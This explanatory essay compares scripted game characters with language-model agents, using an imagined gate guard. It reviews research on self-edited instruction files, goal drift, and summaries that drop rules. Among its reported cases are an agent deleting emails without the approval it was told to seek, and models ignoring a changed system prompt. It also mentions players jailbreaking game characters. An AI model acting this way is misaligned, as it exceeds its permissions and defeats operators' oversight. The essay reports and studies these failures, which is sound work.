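A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, even if nobody has written to it. At a heartbeat, the guard could check whether the sun has set and, if so, shut the gate, even with no traveller in sight. The timer is as mechanical as "If night falls" in a script, but the script's developer also wrote what happens next. After a heartbeat, the model produces the next action from the files and whatever it finds.

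OpenClaw advises users to keep voice and style in SOUL.md and operating rules in AGENTS.md. The division helps people maintain the files, but the model receives both as text, so "You are gruff but kind" in one file could affect how strictly the guard applies the pass rule in the other. According to the same advice, the software inserts SOUL.md into the model's text in normal sessions. One passage in Bau Lab's account agrees with this, but another describes the agent opening SOUL.md as its first action, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. In that case, an agent that skipped the step would start work without its character.

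### Instructions that the agent can rewrite

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by telling the agent, "This file is yours to evolve." It also asks the agent to tell the user about any change. According to Bau Lab, an agent can edit its other files as well.

Suppose the guard meets the wounded girl on Monday, and the random draw selects opening the gate. The girl recovers and her parents thank him. That evening, the model adds a line to AGENTS.md: "Hurt children may come in without a pass." On Tuesday, the instructions include that line from the start, and the guard lets in a boy with a broken arm almost automatically. Given the odds in the table, Monday could easily have gone another way and led to a different rule or none. A chance result has become a standing rule here, whereas the scripted guard's random choice between two actions had no lasting effect.

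"Initial" instructions can therefore mean either the text that existed before the agent's first session or the text at the start of today's session. If the agent can't edit its files, the two are the same unless a person changes the files. The guard's instructions on Tuesday come partly from the operator and partly from what happened on Monday. What the guard encountered that day may carry more weight in its instructions than it did as an old conversation.

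Even a single edit can have several authors. OpenClaw offers a ready-made message that users can send to ask the agent to rewrite SOUL.md with eight changes, such as stronger opinions and shorter answers. The agent must add one sentence word for word but choose its own wording for most of the other changes. Bau Lab lists an agent called Flux that started from a conversation with another agent instead of a human setup. That description comes from the agents or the people working with them, so it is weak evidence of how much a human had prepared.

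The operator still has a good deal of control. They chose software that lets the agent edit its files, and they left the invitation to do so in the template. They can also lock the files or keep every old version, and OpenClaw recommends keeping versions to anyone who wants a stable personality. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated business for 500 days, separates the human's text from the agent's more strictly. At the start of each simulated week, the test software clears the history and keeps only the system prompt and a memory file that the agent can edit, so a reader can tell what the experimenters wrote from what the agent added.

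The agents' notes in *CEO-Bench* also show how differently models can develop. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 adjusted its plan throughout, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 settled fairly early into waiting and protecting its cash.

### How long instructions hold

An agent can stop following its instructions even if nobody edits them. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as one to answer only in French or one to be joyful. At each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and used a small program to check whether the answer followed its prompt. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the chatbot followed its own instructions less and less as the rounds went on, and began to follow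 the other copy's.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied agents with a goal rather than conversations. Their agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt told it, for example, to maximise profits. Emails and news reports then pressed it to cut carbon emissions, but never ordered it to. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, both with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 would give a drift score of 0.2.

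With a plain prompt to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure favoured profit, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the researchers reminded the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and told it to spend the whole budget on that goal.

In a harder version, the agent first had to seek profit so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch to cutting them. GPT-4o mini had trouble switching after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it was slightly less reliable at selling the old ones.

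Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly drifted over 30 steps under pressure. But when the models were given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and continued from it for ten more steps, several kept going in the wrong direction or did not fully recover. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

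The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order, nearly all the models recovered from the same kind of bad start. A new gate guard who takes over a log full of people admitted without passes might or might not return to the rule, and the operator could not predict from one successful test what a guard in another town would do.

### A quarter of one per cent

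An agent's initial instructions can still matter after they have become a tiny part of its text, which happens quickly. For example, 500 tokens of instructions make up only 0.25 per cent of a text that has grown to 200,000 tokens.

The example of the wounded child shows why a sentence's share of the text is a poor measure of its influence. To measure influence, we have to change the sentence, keep everything else the same and compare the probabilities of the actions. In the table, the two columns differ by 0.25, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10. Half the sum of these differences is 0.30, so "Make no exceptions, even in an emergency", which is only about ten tokens long, shifts 30 per cent of the probability from some actions to others. With a merchant who has a valid pass, it would shift almost none, although its share of the text would be the same.

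Those odds are invented, but Arike and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They replaced the first phase of the harder task with a single message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original. The instructions were still as far back in the text, yet in nearly every case the models drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of such replies grew. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

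Li and colleagues examined attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. If the model spread its attention evenly, the system prompt's share would shrink steadily with every new token. In the part of the model they plotted, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped after the other speaker's turn. The researchers showed that attention to the prompt fell along with obedience to it, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, so even attention is only an indirect measure.

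The share can also stay the same while the influence nearly disappears. Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually did. An operator who changes the guard's rule at noon may therefore find that the guard keeps following the old one.

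### Rules lost in a summary

Instructions that are no longer in the text a model is processing can't influence it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks usually has the model summarise its work as the text nears that limit and then continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that a summary leaves out from rules that stay in a long text but lose influence.

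Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied the effect with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program and was forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or base its version on the original's code. These three rules were in the user's first message, not the system prompt. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. The figures come from two programming tasks, and another language model checked the summaries. An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from the summary, since its training may discourage the behaviour the rule forbids.

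The operator might not notice when a summary drops an instruction. More frequent summaries made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks, because the agents could reread their files to find out what they had built. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

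*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary of the conversation kept a user's request to delete promotional and spam emails but left out the condition that the agent get approval first. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without asking. In the paper's test on real programming sessions, at most 28.6 per cent of such conditions survived summarization. The paper proposes extracting these conditions and storing them separately from the summary.

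In Salle and colleagues' set-up, the software put the system prompt back in front of every new summary, so the guard's pass rule would be kept. If the mayor told him during the conversation to admit nobody from the next village until the fever had passed, that order would exist only in the conversation, and a later summary might omit it before then.

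## What "autonomous" means, tested on simple machines

If a summary omits the mayor's order about the next village, the guard may admit a traveller from there though nobody told him to. Some people would call this autonomous behaviour, while others would say he is still doing the operator's job and has merely lost an order. Computer scientists already disagreed about the word in the 1990s, and their definitions differ widely on what counts as autonomous.

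Simple cases show the differences best. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A payroll program reads the hours people worked, calculates their wages and stops. The sphex, a digger wasp, stocks its burrow with food for its young, following what many writers describe as a rigid routine. The other two cases are the scripted guard, who follows five rules, and the instructed guard, run by a language model using the operator's paragraph.

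### Why a thermostat can be an autonomous agent

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to separate software agents from ordinary programs. They compared ten existing definitions and found some too loose. For example, if sensing only means receiving input and acting only means producing output, every program is an agent. Under their own, stricter definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, and it senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

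The payroll program fails both because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next time and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. The thermostat passes because it senses a cold room, turns on the heating and later senses a warmer room. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". The temperature the owner chose still counts as the thermostat's own agenda, since an agent's agenda may consist of goals "designed in by some other agent". The wasp's evolved drives also count as an agenda.

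Small changes that an accountant would hardly notice could bring the payroll program close to meeting the whole definition. Franklin and Graesser, discussing another definition, ask what we should say if the program "called itself on a certain day of the month". Suppose it also checks the company's bank balance before paying anyone. Last month's wages lowered that balance, so the program's earlier output now affects its input.

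The scripted guard passes more easily. He senses a traveller, opens the gate, senses that the traveller has gone through, and carries on for as long as the game runs. A game counts as an environment because Franklin and Graesser allow for agents that live in artificial worlds on a computer screen. The instructed guard passes for the same reasons. A language model that answers a single question looks more like the payroll program, and the loop around the model supplies the missing conditions.

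Franklin and Graesser also list properties for classifying agents. They consider every agent "autonomous", which they explain as exercising control over its own actions. They treat "flexible", meaning "actions are not scripted", as a separate, optional property. In their scheme, the scripted guard is therefore an autonomous agent that lacks flexibility.

Franklin and Graesser's list requires every agent to be goal-oriented, in the sense that it "does not simply act in response to the environment", but a thermostat only responds to the temperature. They expected their definition to fail in borderline cases, and it probably does here.

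### Acting without supervision

One of the ten definitions they compared was a weak notion of an agent that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings published in 1995 for researchers with different aims to share. It requires four properties. The first is autonomy, which means that the agent operates without direct intervention by people or other agents and has some control over its actions and internal state. The others are social ability (communicating with other agents or people), reactivity (responding in good time to changes) and pro-activeness (pursuing goals on its own initiative as well as responding).

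The thermostat arguably has autonomy and reactivity but lacks the other two. The scripted guard speaks to travellers, though only in fixed lines, and his shutting the gate at dusk could be seen as initiative or as just a response to the dark. A guard with a planner more plausibly pursues a goal, since he lights the beacon when someone has cut the bell rope. The instructed guard can meet all four conditions, especially if a heartbeat lets him act when no traveller has spoken to him.

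Many recent definitions keep only the part about intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed an agent to operate "without user involvement". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes an agent with low autonomy as one that often pauses for approval. This is useful to measure, but it has little to do with how much an agent works out for itself. A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it. If the instructed guard had to ask the mayor before every decision, he would have less autonomy in this sense than the thermostat, however well he reasoned about wet passes. Both works apply their definitions only to AI agents, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats agency as a separate concept, so neither implies this ranking.

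*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, separates autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs on benchmarks. A guard may get better at spotting forged passes while the mayor supervises him as closely as before. According to the survey, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, and most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

### Relying on the designer's knowledge

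In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig judge an agent's autonomy by where its knowledge comes from. The more an agent relies on its own percepts (what it perceives at a given moment) rather than on what its designer already knew, the more autonomous it is.

The thermostat ranks very low in autonomy. It senses the temperature all day, but what it senses never changes its rule for responding. A thermostat that learned when the family usually came home, and warmed the house in time, would rank higher. Russell and Norvig's own example is a vacuum cleaner that learns where and when dirt will appear.

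Russell and Norvig use the sphex wasp to show what happens without such learning. The wasp stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. They say she does this even after dozens of interruptions, because she can't learn that her plan is failing.

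Real wasps may be less rigid. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) calls this an "old and questionable anecdote" that cognitive scientists kept repeating, and contrasts its clear message with the experimental findings. Jean-Henri Fabre first reported the repetition in 1879, and the latest experimental study Keijzer could find dates from 1985. The anecdotal wasp is still a useful test case, as long as it isn't treated as a finding about insects.

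The scripted guard resembles that wasp. Suppose his developer wrote a rule that he must shut an open gate. If the latch is broken and the gate swings open whenever he shuts it at night, he will keep shutting it until morning.

Russell and Norvig don't recommend complete autonomy from the start. An agent with no experience and no help from its designer would have to act at random, as a guard trained by reward does with his first travellers. They regard the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, so they wouldn't worry much about whether a thermostat is one. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but the description would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

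### Choosing the means and choosing the end

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal, from motivational autonomy, the freedom to choose the goal itself. An agent may have either or both. A guard who can decide how to protect the gate, but not whether to protect it, has only executive autonomy. In a later talk, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) describes having goals of one's own as the complete form of autonomy.

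Castelfranchi also regards autonomy as relational, meaning that an agent is autonomous from someone or something in particular. The instructed guard has considerable autonomy from the operator when he decides what to do about a wet pass. He may have much less autonomy from the traveller, since in experiments by Saebo and colleagues, a few comments in the code changed what some programming agents did.

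An agent can also have more or less choice of means. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes close delegation, which specifies the actions completely, from open delegation, which leaves some of them to the agent. The two texts for the guards show the difference. The developer wrote "If a traveller draws a weapon, ring the alarm bell", and the operator wrote "If there is danger, ring the alarm bell". The action is the same, but the instructed guard has to judge what counts as danger.

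Open delegation has a price. The more an agent can solve problems for itself, the likelier it is to do something other than what its client expected. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways in which a helpful agent can depart from a request, and three of their categories fit the wounded girl without a pass:

- In literal help, the guard does exactly what the operator asked and keeps the gate shut.
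- In overhelp, he keeps it shut and also rings for a doctor.
- In hyper-critical help, he opens it, because he judges that the operator would not want a child to bleed to death and had simply failed to think of the case.

Even the guard who opens the gate is serving what he takes to be the operator's interests, so disobeying an instruction doesn't by itself show that an agent has chosen its own goal.

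Luck and d'Inverno set a stricter standard in *Autonomy*, where an autonomous agent must generate its own goals from motivations, which are lasting desires or preferences. Their example is greed, which is not itself a goal but can lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. On their account, a thermostat is an agent because it serves somebody's goal, but it is not autonomous. They cite Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" in support, although Franklin and Graesser explicitly included goals that somebody else had designed into the agent.

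The instructed guard is harder to classify. Suppose the operator has written "You are gruff but kind" and the guard then tries to find the girl a doctor. Luck and d'Inverno allow designers to supply an agent's motivations, so if the written kindness counts as a motivation, the guard has generated a goal of his own. But finding a doctor could equally be a means of being kind, which was the operator's idea. The same action can be both a goal and a means to a broader goal, so one has to specify which goal is in question before asking who chose it. None of these definitions settles whether anyone's goals are ultimately their own, which is a question about free will.

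### Fixed paths and chosen paths

In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, which follow a path that a programmer fixed in code, from agents, in which the model chooses the path. This distinction applies only to systems that use a language model. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the same distinction.

A gate can also run on a workflow in which a language model only labels each pass "valid", "invalid" or "unclear". Ordinary code then opens the gate, refuses entry or sends the traveller to the clerk. Anthropic calls this pattern routing. The model does judge the wet pass, perhaps better than the scripted guard could, but it can't check with the woman who issued the pass because the code has no branch for that.

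Other workflows come closer to agents. In one on Anthropic's list, a central model divides a task into parts and gives them to other models. The programmer wrote this procedure, but the model decides what the parts are. An agent in Anthropic's sense begins with a command from a person or a discussion with one, so it need not choose its goal or start by itself. It may also stop to ask for advice.

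*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead separates agents from workflows by a cycle of gathering information, acting and observing the outcome. A thermostat goes through much the same cycle. The instructed guard differs because a model chooses its next action in each cycle, while the thermostat always applies the same rule.

The table shows the results for all five cases. The wasp is the one in the anecdote.

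| Case | Franklin and Graesser: an autonomous agent? | Wooldridge and Jennings: all four properties? | Russell and Norvig: how much autonomy? | Castelfranchi: choice of means or ends? | Anthropic: workflow or agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Very little | Neither | Neither, as it has no language model |
| Payroll program | No | No | Very little | Neither | Neither, as it has no language model |
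| Sphex wasp | Yes | Outside the definition, which covers computer systems | Very little | No choice of means, though no person set the end | Neither, as it has no language model |
| Scripted guard | Yes | Doubtful, as he shows little initiative | Very little | Neither | Neither, as he has no language model |
| Instructed guard | Yes | Yes, if he can also act unprompted | More than the others, but how much depends on how one counts training | Means | Agent |

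Only Franklin and Graesser's definition clearly puts the two guards in the same class. They meant it to exclude programs like the payroll program, and it does that well, but we can't use it to identify what the operator gained by replacing the script.

### Whose knowledge is in a trained model?

Russell and Norvig's test is hard to apply to the instructed guard. The model's tendency to help a bleeding child, such as the wounded girl, comes from training. If training counts as the designer's prior knowledge, the guard relies heavily on that knowledge and has little autonomy, but if it counts as the model's own experience, he has a lot of autonomy.

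There are good reasons to count the model's training as prior knowledge. The model developer chose the texts and the rewards, training was over before the guard met his first traveller, and the weights don't change while he works. Prior knowledge doesn't have to be written down as rules, since Russell and Norvig treat the wasp's instincts as built in, and nobody wrote those down either. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on agents whose values go wrong, describes agents meeting new challenges by "leveraging prior knowledge". But the same sentence also mentions skills that the model learned in training, so the wording doesn't clearly support either view.

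On the other hand, Russell and Norvig want agents to learn because a designer's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. The model developer probably had no view about wounded children at town gates and could not have listed everything the model learned. During reinforcement learning, the model also produced answers, received rewards and changed as a result, much as the vacuum cleaner learns about dirt. Russell and Norvig say that after enough experience an agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent of its prior knowledge". A trained model has arguably reached that point by the time the operator first uses it.

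The answer depends partly on whether we take the agent to be the model or the guard. Training is part of the model's past, but the guard began when the operator wrote the paragraph, so everything learned in training is prior knowledge for the guard. Russell and Norvig also contrast only two sources of knowledge, the designer and the agent, whereas most of what the model learned came from a third source, the millions of people who wrote its training texts.

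We can still test whether the guard corrects a failing plan, which the wasp could not do. If he shuts the gate with the broken latch five times, his history will contain five failures, and the model may have him ring the bell or ask a traveller to fetch a carpenter. He would then have adapted to what he perceived, without any change in the model's weights. He would forget the latch by the next session unless the software saved a note about it.

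The adaptation isn't certain, either. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing profit after the system prompt had told them to cut emissions, which resembles the wasp's behavior. The instructed guard ranks above the scripted one on either view of training, because he can at least sometimes use what has just happened to him. We can't use the test to determine how far above until we decide whose knowledge is in the weights.

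### Five questions in place of one word

The thermostat is an autonomous agent in one column of the table and has hardly any autonomy in another. Both results are correct because the word "autonomous" covers several properties. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, list goal autonomy, norm autonomy, discretion and control autonomy among its forms. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also treats autonomy as having several dimensions, but for its experiments it combines freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals and means as "self-directedness".

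Five questions cover most of what people disagree about when they compare game characters with language-model agents. The answer to any one of them can change with little or no change to the other four.

1. Who picks each action? The two guards at the gate differ mainly in this. A person gave both of them their task, a traveller's arrival sets both of them going, only a person can change their instructions, and nobody intervenes while they work. But a rule that the developer wrote picks the scripted guard's response to a wet pass, while the model picks the instructed guard's.

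2. Who sets the goal? Suppose an operator writes "You live in this town. Find something useful to do", and the model settles on guarding the gate. From then on, this guard might do exactly what the instructed guard does, but the operator never told him to guard anything. The operator did give him the very general goal of being useful, so the answer can be a matter of degree.

3. What starts the activity? A clerk can start the payroll program by hand, or a timer can start it on the last day of the month. The calculation is the same either way. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a stronger kind of initiative, in which the agent itself decides when the moment has come. A heartbeat falls between the two, because a person sets the timer but the model decides whether there is anything to do. Bolin's example of Codex shows the opposite combination, since the program waits for a request and the model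 may then pick hundreds of actions.

4. Who can change the instructions? Take two instructed guards with the same text in AGENTS.md, and lock the file for one of them. On Monday they have the same choices. That evening the other guard can add a line about hurt children, and on Tuesday the two work from different rules, although no person has touched either file.

5. Does a person steer during the run? The mayor could ask the instructed guard to send him a message about every doubtful pass and wait for approval. The model would still propose each action, and the guard's goal and instructions would be the same as before, but the gate would open only when the mayor agreed. A traveller could not see any of this. She would watch the guard look at her ruined pass, hesitate and let her in, and she would have no way of telling whether he had made the decision alone.

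## Game characters that run on language models

A player often can't tell how much of a game character's behaviour is scripted, because developers can use a language model for as much or as little of that behaviour as they like. The model might write lines that the studio checks before release, or it might plan the character's whole day.

Researchers have tried most of the possibilities between scripted characters and autonomous agents. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 42 papers published between 2023 and 2026, selected from 377 records in three academic databases. Only 20 of these papers study characters that human players meet. The other 22 study agents in simulations and research environments, and a game could borrow those agents' designs.

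In 37 of the 42 papers, researchers describe the character's persona in the prompt, as the operator does for the gate guard. The papers differ more in what the model controls. In 15 papers the model produces only speech, in another 15 it produces speech and actions, and in 10 it acts without holding conversations.

### Lines generated before release

The most cautious method is to use the model only during development, so that the finished game contains no language model. A developer could ask a model for twenty ways of saying "No pass, no entry", delete the bad ones and put the rest in the game.

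Mian and colleagues describe a prototype called BPST. Before release, a model generates several versions of each branch of a conversation, each in a different emotional tone. During play, a small learning algorithm picks among them in less than a second, based on feedback from the conversation.

The guard might then become friendlier to a polite traveller, but he could only say lines that the developer had been able to read beforehand. BPST's characters therefore still follow a script, although a machine wrote much of it and the program adjusts which parts it uses.

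A developer can also let the model decide during play and store its answer for reuse. In *Infinite Craft*, a game without characters, players combine elements such as water and fire to make new things. Gallotta, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Games*, infer from playing it that the game queries a model only once for each combination and stores the result in a database. If the gate worked like this, the model would decide how the guard treats the first traveller with a wet pass, and that decision would be added to the guard's table and applied to every later traveller with a wet pass.

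### A model that only talks

*Killer on Board*, a murder mystery game built by researchers, uses a language model during play, but only for the characters' dialogue. The model is small and runs on the player's own computer. A behaviour tree switches the characters between states, and the game engine's ordinary navigation moves them around. The researchers fill in a template for each character with relationships, a daily schedule and what the character has seen.

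At the gate, this arrangement would enforce the pass rule, but the model might still generate "Very well, go in" while the behaviour tree kept the gate shut. The traveller would probably think the guard was lying or broken. To prevent that, the developer has to tell the model what the behaviour tree is doing or check the guard's lines against it.

According to Gallotta and colleagues, each character in Ubisoft's 2024 Neo NPC demonstration had a carefully handwritten persona and responded within the limits of the story. Players could plan a heist with the characters or try to talk about something else.

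### A model that picks the goal

In Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir's system, a program lists the goals that are possible in the current situation, a language model picks one, and a planner finds the steps to reach it. The model therefore can't pick an impossible goal, such as having a guard ring a bell after someone has cut the rope.

Researchers tested game characters that run on language models in a scene with a burning car, a man named Peter inside it and a fire extinguisher nearby. Each character had a short description of its role and duty. A firefighter whose description put saving people first always went to rescue Peter. Another, whose description put fighting fires first, usually put out the fire but occasionally rescued Peter instead. A paramedic and an ordinary bystander also tended to rescue him, although their descriptions favored other actions. To keep the bystander away from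 the car, the researchers had to write that he would do nothing dangerous if someone better qualified was there.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir think the model's training explains this, because the common sense it learned competes with the character's description. They had set the model to give its most likely answer rather than draw one at random, so chance is probably not the main explanation. A developer who wants a cold-hearted character may have to counteract the model's training.

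Here the model chooses the goal and a planner works out the means, whereas the operator set the goal for the instructed guard at the gate and left the means to the model. The model's choice is still narrow, because the developers wrote only five general goals: save someone, heal someone, put out a fire, call the firefighters, or do nothing. Comforting someone was not among them, so nobody in the scene could comfort Peter while he waited.

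### The villagers of Smallville

Much of this research builds on *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). They put 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated small town in the style of *The Sims*, and used a language model to plan and carry out the characters' days.

Each character started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's, for example, describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists the neighbours he knows and what he thinks of them. The software split the paragraph into separate statements and stored them as his first memories. It then added everything he noticed, did or said.

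The model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, couldn't process all those memories at once, so the software had to choose among them. It scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, scaled each score from 0 to 1, and added them up. The recency score fell by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the software last used the memory. The model rated each event's importance from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up near the top.

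Suppose the gate guard works like this and a traveller holds up a wet pass. With made-up scores, three of his memories might compare as follows:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miller's wife had a wet pass, and it was genuine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A robber cut the bell rope | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| I ate bread at noon | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

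If the text given to the model has room for only one memory, it includes the one about the miller's wife, which makes the guard more likely to open the gate. The method resembles a utility system, except that it scores memories instead of actions. The researchers wrote the formula that selected the memories, and the model determined how the characters acted on them.

Two or three times a day, the software also had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, for example that a student named Klaus was dedicated to his research. Each morning, the model wrote a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then divided it into smaller steps. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

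### Who planned the party?

The best-known result from Smallville is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers had given Isabella, who runs the café, the intention to hold one from five to seven on 14 February. They had also given her friend Maria a crush on Klaus.

The model generated the rest. Isabella invited people she met and spent the afternoon before the party decorating the café. Maria helped her and asked Klaus to come with her. By the end of two simulated days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, including Isabella. The researchers checked that the other twelve had each heard about it in a conversation. Five of those twelve came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

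Park and colleagues write that the characters spread the invitations "autonomously", and nobody scripted who would tell whom. But the party was the researchers' idea, and the character Isabella chose only how to carry it out. A developer who wants a party in the game can get one by telling a single character to hold it.

Maria's invitation is a better candidate for a goal of a character's own, because her crush gave her a motive and nobody told her to act on it. Still, the model's training data must contain many examples of people inviting their crush to a Valentine's Day party, so her invitation was fairly predictable. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that their characters' behaviour does not imply "genuine agency", and compare the characters to animated Disney characters.

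The characters also made mistakes that a script would have prevented. Some walked into shops after closing time, and others entered an occupied one-person bathroom. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, however odd, and gradually took on other characters' interests. The researchers suspect that the model's post-training made the characters too agreeable. This would be a problem in a character meant to turn players away, such as a gate guard.

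### How believable the characters were

To test believability, Park and colleagues asked the characters questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in online games.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
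|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without general conclusions | 26.88 |
| Without conclusions or plans | 25.64 |
| People paid to answer in character | 22.95 |
| Without any of the stored memories | 21.21 |

The memory system clearly helped. The comparison with human writers is weaker than it seems, because the writers were online workers rather than professionals, and the researchers included them only as a basic standard. None of the five conditions was a scripted character. Interviews also mostly test what a character says about itself, and a character that describes its day convincingly may still act implausibly, for example by walking into a closed shop.

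Later researchers have not solved the problem of memory. Only 31 per cent of the papers Mian and colleagues analysed describe characters with long-term memory. Characters still contradict themselves within a single session, and no system in the review stays coherent over many sessions.

### The few comparisons with scripts

Only seven of the 42 papers compare a model-driven character with scripted dialogue or a static character. Nineteen compare a system with reduced versions of itself, as Park and colleagues did, and sixteen make no comparison.

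The seven studies can show that certain players preferred one prototype to one script, but not that models make better characters in general. User studies in this field typically have 25 to 30 participants, often students from one place, and researchers measure the results on different scales. The quality of the script also matters, since a few lines written for an experiment are much easier to beat than dialogue that a studio has polished for years.

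*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) compared characters that players could talk to in their own words with characters that offered a list of replies. The open conversations gave players a stronger sense of their own autonomy. But players had to work harder to decide what to say, were less sure how the characters would respond, and trusted the system less. Their overall experience improved only slightly. The experiment changed both how players spoke and how the characters answered, so it can't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of having to type.

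Players can enjoy these games. PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy their company* covers a study of *Dead Meat*, a detective game in which players question suspects in their own words. The game's maker and the University of Bristol ran the study with 68 people, and 95 per cent found the game enjoyable. Each person played for only 20 minutes, and the players seem to have known about the AI characters beforehand, so people who dislike the idea may have stayed away. The percentage also doesn't show whether the same players would have enjoyed scripted answers less.

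### Why studios keep scripts

A character that runs on a model is harder to test than a table of states, and the developer has to start testing again if the supplier updates or withdraws the model. Saved games also have to store everything that affects the guard's next answer, because a player who reloads one expects him to remember the same conversation.

Speed also matters. In the review, reported response times for large models on remote servers range from 2.6 to 15 seconds, though only seven of the 42 papers give any times. Small models that run on the player's machine can be much faster. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir got answers in about half a second on a mid-range computer. But the small model used in *Killer on Board* proved too weak to give the characters distinct personalities.

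Ubisoft had the same trouble with Teammates, its experimental successor to Neo NPC. Players in Teammates give spoken orders to fellow soldiers, and early versions took more than three seconds to respond, according to Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026). Maxime Sazadaly, an engineer on the project, said players would not see a soldier as intelligent after such a delay, even if it did the right thing.

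A language model on a server costs money every time a character speaks, whereas a scripted line costs nothing more once it is in the game. Mian and colleagues calculate that a million daily players having 50 exchanges each would generate 50 million requests a day. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per request, the total would be $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Running the model on the player's machine avoids this bill but makes the game larger and uses computing power that the graphics also need.

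Age ratings depend on what a game contains, but a studio can't promise much about characters that could say almost anything. Players of the mystery game *Vaudeville* deliberately got its characters to break their rules and shared the methods that worked. In another project, the model filled gaps in a short personality description with violence that the developers had not intended. Only two of the 42 papers describe systems with safeguards that operate during play.

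Players can also disrupt a game's story by persuading characters of made-up events. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* quotes a player of *Where Winds Meet*, a commercial martial-arts game, who convinced a character that he had fathered a child with her character, demanded child support and later told him that the child had died. This does little harm if he is a passer-by, but a character who has to reveal the murderer in the last act has to be harder to persuade.

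Gallotta and colleagues distinguish characters central to the plot from background characters, whose small talk needs fewer limits. However, *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) cites research in which models had trouble keeping even characters' passing remarks in context.

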